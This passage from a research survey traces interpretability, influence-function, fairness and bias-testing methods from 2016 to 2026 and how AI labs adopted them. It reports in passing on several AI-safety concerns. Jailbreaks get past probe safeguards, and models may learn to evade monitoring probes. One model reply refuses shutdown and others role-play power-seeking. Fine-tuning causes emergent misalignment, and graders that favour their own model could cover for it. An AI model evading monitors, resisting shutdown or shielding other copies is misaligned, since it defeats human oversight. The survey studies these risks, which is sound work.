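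$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \bigl(v \cdot u_d - b_d\bigr)\,u_d$$

The sum covers two directions, one for race and one for gender. If the group means lie at 1 and 3 along the race direction, b is 2, and an activation at 2.8 moves to 2. Moving everything to 0 is simpler, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

The bias fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B.

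One experiment by Karvonen and Marks comes close to testing the objection in *Lipstick on a Pig* that bias can survive in indirect signals. They removed the names from the CVs and added membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black college such as Howard University or from a mostly White one such as Georgetown. The models again favoured candidates whose college suggested they were Black, and the intervention removed most of this bias even though its directions came from explicit signals such as names. This is good evidence that the race direction captured more than names. It does not show that the models had lost the information about race, but Karvonen and Marks were only trying to stop that information from affecting the decisions.

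The study covers two racial groups and two genders, and employers who use a commercial model over the internet cannot edit its activations, as the method requires. Still, the study uses essentially the 2016 procedure for its original purpose, so gender debiasing counts as adopted, at least in research. Karvonen and Marks cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, INLP and LEACE as forerunners, but not TCAV. Belrose, who worked on LEACE, also helped develop the midpoint technique.

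### Probes in deployed safeguards

Probes are more widely used in practice than steering, largely because they cost so little to run. A company that wants to catch people misusing its model can have a second language model read every request, but this may double the cost of running the service. A probe adds only a small calculation because it uses activations the first model already computes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in the public versions of Gemini. Several of the researchers, including János Kramár, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, had earlier worked on attribution patching. The paper traces the linear probe to Alain and Bengio.

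The simplest version scores every token in a prompt and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where x_j is the activation for token j, n is the number of tokens and w is the learned direction. This fails on long prompts. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and all other tokens score 0. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, but in one of 10,000 tokens it is 0.004, and the probe misses the request.

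Training on long prompts would help, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised training costs more than tenfold, so they instead changed how the probe combines the scores. One design, MultiMax, uses several directions and takes the highest-scoring token for each. Another takes a weighted average of the scores in each window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example above, that average is 4 however long the prompt is.

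The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro prompted to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two worked even better, with fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The combined system uses the probe's score when it is very high or very low, and otherwise sends the request to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues report that their probing techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and long conversations remain difficult. Harmful requests about hacking also closely resemble legitimate questions from people who defend computer systems. A probe is therefore one of several safeguards, alongside separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs.

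Probes count as adapted, since Alain and Bengio used them to study what a network's layers represent, whereas Google uses them to decide which requests to block. Google is monitoring users, but alignment researchers would also like to use probes to monitor the model itself, for example to detect deception. This is harder because training may teach the model to evade them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) considers using probes during training, both to track harmful behaviour and as a training signal. Researchers do not yet know whether probes would still work on a model that deliberately tried to evade them, particularly if training rewarded it for a low probe score.

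## Influence functions: tracing outputs to training examples, 2017 to 2026

A prediction can also be explained by finding the training examples behind it, whereas attribution scores, circuits and concept directions describe the finished model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates how a prediction would change if one training example were removed or given more weight. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model without that example, so testing every example in a dataset of a million would take a million training runs. The paper replaces the retraining with a formula called an influence function, which comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s.

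### The formula and its first uses

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples, where the loss L measures the model's error on one example. The influence of a training example z on the loss at a test example is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

The factors are easiest to read from right to left:

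- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the weights. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, and so no influence.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It records how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. Multiplying by its inverse gives a large movement in directions that the rest of the data barely constrain, and a small one elsewhere.
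- ∇L(z_test, θ) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss at the test example.

The result is the rate at which the test loss changes as z gets more weight. Removing z changes its weight from 1/n to 0, so the predicted change in test loss is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

Suppose the data are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the model is a single number θ with squared error (x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 1. Removing the 4 lowers the mean to 0, a change of −1. Influence functions approximate this change without refitting the model. The gradient at the 4 is 2(1 − 4) = −6 and the Hessian is 2, so θ moves at a rate of −(−6)/2 = 3 as the 4 gains weight. Removing the 4 changes its weight by −1/4, so the estimated change in θ is 3 × (−1/4) = −0.75.

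The prediction is too small because H still includes the curvature that the 4 contributed. For a mean of n data points, the formula gives (n − 1)/n of the true change, so the error would be negligible with 10,000 points.

Koh and Liang compared the influence formula's predictions with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network with about 2,600 weights, the correlation was 0.86, even though the network did not meet the formula's assumptions.

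In one test of the method, they trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing most of the children who had not returned. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But for one of the misclassified children, the influence scores of those four training examples were 30 to 40 times as high as the next highest. In another test, influence scores helped a simulated reviewer find mislabelled emails in a spam dataset faster than checking the emails with the highest loss.

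### Doubts about deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually satisfy neither condition. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) measured how much this matters by comparing influence scores with the effects of retraining.

On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small network like the one from 2017 and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper image classifier. In a tiny network whose Hessian could be computed exactly, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when the network was trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, both correlations measured for each of two test images were below 0.15.

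Part of the problem on ImageNet was the standard of comparison, which was retraining the model without a given photograph. When Basu and colleagues trained the model a little longer on all the photographs, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million would probably change the loss much less, so the effect would be hard to measure by retraining.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts. Two are errors of calculation, from treating a curve as a straight line and from inverting the Hessian approximately, and these were small. The larger three are differences between the formula and the experiment:

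- Retraining starts from random weights and may end at a different solution, while the formula starts from the trained model.
- Software adds a small "damping" term to make the Hessian invertible, which also keeps the weights near their current values.
- Most networks stop training early, so part of what retraining measures is the effect of more training.

They concluded that influence functions estimate something else, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained weights θˢ, it finds the weights that minimise

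$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D\bigl(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\bigr) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

where f is the model's output, D measures how far its outputs on the training data have moved, ε is the weight taken away from z, and λ is the damping. In words, the model becomes worse at z while keeping its other predictions, and its weights, nearly as they were. For ResNet-20 on handwritten digits, influence scores had a correlation of 0.09 with retraining from scratch and 0.81 with the PBRF.

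This means influence functions are still useful for some purposes. Bae and colleagues argue that someone looking for mislabelled examples doesn't need an exact prediction of what retraining would do. But a developer who plans to delete data and retrain does need one, so the 2020 criticism still applies to that use. The error from the straight-line approximation also grew sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more examples at once.

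### Anthropic's study of larger models

Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse, who both worked on the PBRF, then applied influence functions to language models at Anthropic. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. The largest model in any earlier application they knew of had 300 million. They wanted to know, for example, whether a model that outputs a plea not to be shut down is splicing together passages from its training data or doing something more sophisticated.

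The first obstacle was the Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its matrix of second derivatives has a trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds the matrix from two much smaller ones:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

Here G is a version of the Hessian that suits networks whose training stopped early. A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, S describes the same for the gradients at its outputs, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. EK-FAC then corrects the product's scale along each of its main directions. The software stores about three million numbers for this layer instead of a trillion, and can invert the approximation with little computation. On the 810-million-weight model and several small networks, EK-FAC matched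 the PBRF about as well as the standard iterative method, and was far faster for several queries.

The second obstacle was the amount of training text. Computing a gradient for every passage would take as much computation as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. The researchers compressed the gradients of many queries to fit in memory together, then computed each passage's gradient only once for all of them. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the text, though this was typically at least 10 million passages.

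The highest-scoring passages became more abstract as the models grew. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it wanted to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" but had little to do with the subject; one was about appointing Anglican bishops in the United States after the Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal is sorry that its crew must leave, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

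Two other replies sounded like a dangerous AI. One gave a ruthless plan for making paperclips, and the other announced a goal of gaining power. For the largest model, nearly all the highest-scoring training passages were articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues found neither near-identical sentences nor passages about complex planning, so they concluded that the role-play came from imitation at an abstract level. They call this only weak evidence against sophisticated planning, because a skill learned from a great many examples might leave no single passage with a high score.

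Influence also depended on word order. A passage had much influence on the probability of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" only if it mentioned the office before the name. When the order was reversed, the score was low, and deleting the office did not change it. The remaining influence came from the made-up name.

These results are about pretrained models, while the replies came from a larger model that had also been post-trained. They may explain how the assistant became able to give such a reply, but not why it gave that reply instead of another. The study also checked its scores only against the PBRF, because retraining models of this size would have cost too much.

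### Retraining with the evidence removed

However, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attributed this to approximation errors, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour.

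Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a test with a known answer:

1. Choose a grammatical pattern or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and find the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on everything and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the cases that only the first model gets right, which suggests that it learned them from those sentences.
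4. Check whether influence functions give those sentences high scores.

Sindlinger and colleagues used GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact being traced, and the results varied with the setting and the approximation. The paper cites two earlier studies of facts with similar results. In one, ordinary keyword search was better than influence scores at finding text that states a given fact. In the other, a supporting document ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

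Some of these misses may be reasonable. If a fact appears on a thousand web pages, removing one changes almost nothing, although removing all of them would matter. A sentence can also help a model answer correctly without stating the answer. Still, a high score in the Anthropic study does not establish that a passage taught the model the behaviour it resembles.

### The data behind emergent misalignment

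In 2026, researchers applied influence functions to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. The fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can delete examples and retrain the model.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) measured each training example's influence on a concept direction, such as one for "evil", rather than on a single reply, because scores based on a single reply tend to favour examples with similar wording. They took the idea of a concept vector from TCAV and used directions from Anthropic's work on persona vectors. In their main test, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on four datasets, each half harmless, and then retrained it without the highest-scoring examples. This made the model less "evil" in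 every case, and Concept Influence did best overall.

Projecting each example's activation onto the concept direction was faster than using influence functions and, in many settings, worked about as well. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions and 1,170 for Concept Influence. The projection is a linear probe applied to training data, and it requires no Hessian or gradients.

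In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, all of them harmful. About 45% of the model's replies to a set of test questions were then misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each condition.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
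|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Highest influence | About 40% |
| Lowest influence | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to the same classifier | About 47% |

This is good evidence that the scores carry causal information and capture something besides how harmful an example looks. But they did little to prevent misalignment here, since 40% of the replies were still misaligned. The classifier also did about as well as influence functions when half of the advice was good, which is closer to the problem a developer would normally face.

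Influence scores from one model were less useful for filtering another model's data, so a lab might have to recompute them for each model. Paulo and colleagues also could not explain why some examples matter more. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities had a smaller effect than selecting them by influence.

Tracing the behaviour back to pretraining is harder to verify. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) linked features behind the misalignment to web documents about villains and domination, much as the Anthropic study had linked role-play to science fiction. Fine-tuning on those documents did not make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on instruction-and-response pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. Fine-tuning on a document differs from pretraining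 on it, so the link may still be real. Confirming it would require changing the pretraining data and training again.

Alignment research has adopted influence functions. Koh and Liang wanted to explain a model's behaviour by its training data and to find the examples that made it go wrong. The later studies do both with the same formula, and they cite the 2017 paper or its successors. EK-FAC is the same procedure with a different approximation of the Hessian. Concept Influence is an adaptation, because it replaces the test example with a concept. The adoption is so far limited to research, since none of these studies describes a lab using influence scores to choose training data for a model it released. For filtering data, probes and classifiers need less compute and may well supersede influence functions.

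## Fairness metrics: from error rates by group to bias benchmarks, 2016 to 2026

Attribution scores, circuits and influence functions are used to explain why a model produced an output, while fairness metrics compare how a model treats different groups of people. To calculate them, an analyst needs to know the model's decision about each person, the true outcome and the person's group. A bank can usually assemble all three, but a company testing a chatbot often has none, so the labs had to find tests that supply the missing facts or don't need them.

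### Four definitions of a fair classifier

Suppose a court uses a classifier that either flags a defendant as high risk (Ŷ = 1) or does not (Ŷ = 0). Y is 1 if police arrest the defendant again within two years, and A is the defendant's group, a or b.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = b)$$

The formula for demographic parity omits the actual outcome, Y, which is a serious weakness. A lender could choose carefully among men, approve women at random, and still pass if the two approval rates matched.

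Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), compares only people with the same outcome:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y, A = b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

For y = 0, the formula requires equal false-positive rates, so people who are not rearrested have the same risk of being wrongly flagged in both groups. For y = 1, it requires equal false-negative rates.

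Calibration applies to classifiers that give a score S between 0 and 1. Among people who score 0.7, 70% should have a new arrest, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = b) = s$$

The nearest equivalent for a yes-or-no flag is equal precision, where precision is the share of flagged people who do have a new arrest.

Counterfactual fairness is about individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group:

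$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = 1 \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow b} = 1 \mid X = x, A = a)$$

X is everything else on record about the person, and the arrow means setting the group to a given value and working out the consequences. This test is more demanding than the surname swap, which changes only a name, because someone of another race might also have gone to a different school or lived in a different district. Working out those differences requires a causal model of society, and people can reasonably disagree about which model is right.

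### Why the definitions conflict

In 2016, ProPublica compared the risk scores that COMPAS software gave defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Among people with no new arrest in two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Both claims were broadly correct. ProPublica had compared false-positive rates, while Northpointe was defending something close to calibration.

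Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that the two sides could not both have had what they wanted. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members with a new arrest, and let m be the miss rate. The classifier then correctly flags a share p(1 − m) of the group. If its precision is v, it makes (1 − v)/v wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people with no new arrest, 1 − p, gives

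$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m)$$

A classifier's false-positive rate in a group equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate), where p is the group's base rate. If precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.3 in both groups, the last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the first factor is 1 for one group and 0.25 for the other, so the false-positive rates must differ, at 0.175 and about 0.044.

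| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| With a new arrest | 1,000 | 400 |
| Of these, flagged | 700 | 280 |
| All flagged people | 875 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| With no new arrest | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The classifier also fails demographic parity, since it flags 43.8% of group a and 17.5% of group b.

A court can equalize false-positive rates, but doing so raises the miss rate or lowers precision in at least one group. If it flags fewer people in group a until the rate there is also 4.4%, and precision stays at 0.8, the classifier misses 82.5% of the people in that group who have a new arrest. If the court instead flags more people in group b until the rate reaches 17.5%, with the miss rate still at 0.3, precision in that group falls to 0.5, meaning half of the flags are wrong.

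Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The conflict disappears only when the groups have equal base rates or the classifier never errs. Better prediction shrinks it. At a precision of 0.95, the two false-positive rates in the example would be 3.7% and 0.9%. But no algorithm removes the conflict otherwise, so someone has to decide which kind of error matters most. The base rates are also disputable, because arrest records partly measure where the police looked.

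### What open-ended text lacks

When a user asks a chatbot for help with a letter to a landlord, there is no yes-or-no decision (Ŷ), no later outcome (Y) and usually no mention of the user's race or gender (A).

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, describes further problems that better records would not solve. Text has no sensitive column to delete, which is how some developers once hoped to make classifiers fair. Names, dialect and subject matter reveal a writer's group throughout the text. Companies also often use a language model as one part of a larger system, which can be unfair even if each part is fair.

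Defenders of group metrics reply that people use language models for specific tasks. In *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness in Large Language Model Use Cases* (2024), Dylan Bouchard tests a model together with a particular population of prompts and chooses metrics to suit. Boxin Wang and colleagues did something similar earlier in *DecodingTrust* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 American census records, had the models predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and computed the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds. GPT-4 was more accurate, but its gaps were larger when the test data were unbalanced.

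Labs can also use the metrics to test the filters they place around their models. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A safety filter could have the same fault, and comparing its false-positive rates across dialects would reveal it.

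Chouldechova's arithmetic applies to filters even when no groups are being compared. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations, or two in 100,000, included requests that broke the company's election rules. In 100,000 conversations, a filter that caught both and wrongly blocked 0.1% of the rest would block two bad conversations and about 100 legitimate ones.

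Anthis and colleagues also recommend judging fairness in context, so the two camps disagree less than the title of the Anthis paper suggests. But a frontier lab has to test a model before anyone knows all its uses, which helps explain why the labs turned to other tests.

### BBQ: questions with the answers built in

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) includes the missing facts in the question itself. Alicia Parrish and colleagues, most of them at New York University, published it in 2021. It has more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, such as age, race, disability and religion, and some combinations of them.

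The questions come in pairs. In the first version of one pair, new members of a book club meet the two organisers, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old, and the question is who was forgetful. The text doesn't indicate who, so the correct answer is "unknown". The second version adds that the 78-year-old greeted everyone eagerly while the 22-year-old held back, unable to remember some names, so the correct answer is the 22-year-old. Parrish and colleagues call the first version ambiguous and the second disambiguated. They also swap the two people and reverse the question, so a model can't score well by always naming the younger one.

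The bias score uses only the answers that name a person:

$$s = 2 \times \frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1$$

A model's score, s, is 1 if it always follows the stereotype, −1 if it always goes against it, and 0 if it splits evenly. For ambiguous questions, the researchers multiply s by the error rate, because a model that rarely guesses does less harm. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 ambiguous questions, and 8 of its 10 guesses fit the stereotype. Then s is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, the error rate is 0.1, and the final score is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6%.

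Even when the text gave the answer, the models of 2021 were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if the correct answer fitted a stereotype than if it contradicted one.

Five years later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that the ambiguous half of the test is nearly solved. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. The table also includes two older models from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic updated its test software between the two cards, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

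| Model | Ambiguous: accuracy | Ambiguous: bias | Disambiguated: accuracy | Disambiguated: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 1.41% | 88.1% | −0.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 0.07% | 72.1% | −1.37% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 0.10% | 84.1% | −1.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 0.55% | 72.4% | 1.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0.02% | 82.1% | −2.00% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 0.03% | 89.9% | −0.91% |

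### What a saturated benchmark still shows

Developers cannot use a test to rank new models if every one of them scores about 100%. The test can still reveal a sudden regression, but developers can learn little else from the last few models' accuracy on ambiguous questions.

The bias scores on ambiguous questions are close to zero mainly because the models seldom guess. Sonnet 5 got 1.4% of these questions wrong and had a bias score of 0.55%. If Anthropic uses the original formula, s is 0.55/1.4, or about 0.39, which means that roughly 70% of Sonnet 5's wrong guesses fitted the stereotype. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 gives 78%.

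BBQ's disambiguated questions remain informative, though perhaps not about prejudice. Accuracy on them fell from 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6 to 72.4% for Sonnet 5, almost entirely because Sonnet 5 chose "cannot be determined" when the text had identified the right person. When it did name someone, it was wrong slightly less often than Sonnet 4.6. A model can learn to avoid stereotyped guesses by becoming less likely to name anyone when a question mentions age or race, and the disambiguated questions measure how much accuracy it loses as a result. A model that always answered "unknown" would get full marks on the ambiguous half of BBQ and zero on the disambiguated half.

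That habit also explains the signs in the last column. Mythos 5.1 scores −0.91% because it is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype. Under the original formula, this score means that about 49.5% of its answers that name a person match the stereotype. Sonnet 5 has the opposite tendency. It is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when a passage describes an old man helping a young man who is struggling to remember an event than when the old man is the one struggling.

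Some differences between rows may come from the set-up, because Anthropic turns off step-by-step reasoning for this test except in models that cannot run without it. BBQ has also been public since 2021, so its questions, or discussions of them, may be in the training data.

The larger limitation is that few people use models to answer questions like those in BBQ. A near-zero BBQ bias score is poor evidence that a model will be unbiased in practical decisions such as hiring, where Karvonen and Marks found clear bias, so those decisions need to be tested separately.

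### Swapping the details of a person

Anthropic had built one in 2023. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Alex Tamkin and colleagues used a language model to write 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. "Yes" is always the favourable answer. They filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for 135 versions. In a second set, only a name suggested the person's race and gender.

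Nobody has to know the correct decision. The researchers needed only the probability of "yes" in each version, which they converted to log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

They then estimated how much each attribute shifted the log-odds of a "yes" compared with a 60-year-old white man. If the baseline is an even chance, the log-odds are 0. If changing the person's gender raises the chance of "yes" to 60%, the log-odds rise to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Log-odds allow a fair comparison between scenarios where "yes" is nearly certain and those where it is about as likely as "no".

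Compared with the baseline, Claude 2 was more favourable to women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less favourable to people over 60. Adding a reminder that discrimination is illegal reduced the gaps considerably. Such reminders did not prevent bias in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring prompts, so the 2023 mitigation result does not generalise well. The test has remained useful, and Karvonen and Marks took the scenarios for their race and gender directions from it.

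OpenAI applied the swap to ordinary conversation. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues studied how a user's name, which ChatGPT may have stored from an earlier chat, affects its replies. They reran users' requests with names associated with two genders and four racial groups, and had a second language model judge whether differences between the replies reflected a harmful stereotype. When asked for simple "ECE" projects, an older model interpreted "ECE" as early childhood education if the user had a woman's name and as electrical and computer engineering if the user had a man's name.

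Across all tasks, the rate of harmful stereotypes was about 0.1% for newer models and reached about 1% in some areas for older ones. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story produced the most stereotypes. The judge agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the figures on race are weaker evidence. A 0.1% rate is low for any one user, but it amounts to many replies on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

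Both studies count as frontier labs adopting the surname swap, because they use the 2018 procedure for its original purpose. Adam Kalai, who worked on the OpenAI study, also co-wrote the 2016 paper on removing gender bias from word embeddings.

### Paired political prompts

Tests for political bias need a different kind of prompt pair. If one user asks for an essay in favour of a Republican health policy and another asks for an essay in favour of a Democratic one, the essays should be equally good, even though their content should differ.

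Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of this, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The tasks range from persuasive essays and analysis to funny stories. A Claude model grades each pair on three things:

- Even-handedness: whether both replies are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.
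- Opposing perspectives: whether a reply acknowledges the other side.
- Refusals: whether the model declines the request.

In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. The ranking is approximate because the models ran with different settings and only some had a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Mythos 5.1 later scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny stories and for persuasion, and the refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

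Models score near the maximum on this test too, and it has a weaker basis than BBQ because its prompts have no correct answers to check against. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. The prompts are mostly about American politics, all topics have equal weight, and each exchange is a single request and reply. The test also provides little evidence about advice on whom or what to vote for, but such requests made up only about 0.01% of American conversations in Anthropic's October 2026 sample.

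Claude was grading Claude, which could bias the results, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time. The high agreement between the models suggests that the grading is consistent, though both models could make the same mistakes.

### The swap inside the alignment assessment

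Whether a model is biased towards models like itself is also an alignment question, because labs increasingly use models to check other models. If Claude judges transcripts by Claude more leniently than others, it is an unreliable monitor, and in the worst case copies of a model could conceal one another's misbehaviour.

Anthropic tests for this bias in the September 2026 card. Claude grades transcripts that contain unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user or acting without authorisation. It grades each transcript twice, once when told that an instance of Claude wrote it and once when told that another frontier model did. The bias is the difference between the two scores. For Mythos 5.1 it was 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, in favour of Claude. Anthropic calls the effect quite low, but says Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 to show it clearly.

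Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more so. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2, says the card's alignment part also covers self-serving bias.

The test closely resembles the surname swap, since both keep the document the same, change who it is supposed to come from, and compare the decisions. It counts as adapted because it uses the same design for a new purpose. It is less clear whether the test descends from fairness research. Anthropic traces it to a tendency it noticed in Opus 4.7 and cites no fairness work for it, and experimenters in many fields use matched pairs. A connection is plausible because Samuel Bowman, who worked on BBQ, also co-authored *LLM Evaluators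 Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), an early study of self-preference. By contrast, the gender-bias study behind activation patching explicitly cited fairness research.

In the September card, BBQ and the political pairs appear under "safeguards and harmlessness", along with tests on child safety and mental health. None of the headings in the alignment assessment concerns demographic groups. Anthropic thus routinely tests for social bias as part of a release but does not count this as alignment work. For general-purpose models, the labs' bias tests have superseded demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration across groups, and alignment work has dropped these metrics. A bank or hospital that uses a model to make decisions still has good reason to compute them.

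The self-preference test also has a gap, because it measures only the effect of telling the grader who wrote a transcript. Bowman and his co-authors found that models can often recognise their own writing without being told, and that those better at recognising it favoured it more. Since the transcript is identical in both versions of the test, any favouritism that its style triggers would affect both scores and cancel out.

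## Privacy tools: from protecting records to removing dangerous knowledge, 2016 to 2026

Privacy methods protect the people whose records a model learned from. In 2016 these records were typically medical files or messages typed on a phone, and researchers wanted a model that would turn out almost the same if any one record were removed. Frontier labs have rarely pursued that goal in its strict form. Safety researchers have instead pursued the related goal of building models that lack a whole area of knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous viruses.

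### What differential privacy promises

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. Suppose two training sets, D and D′, differ in a single record, and M is a training procedure with some randomness in it. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

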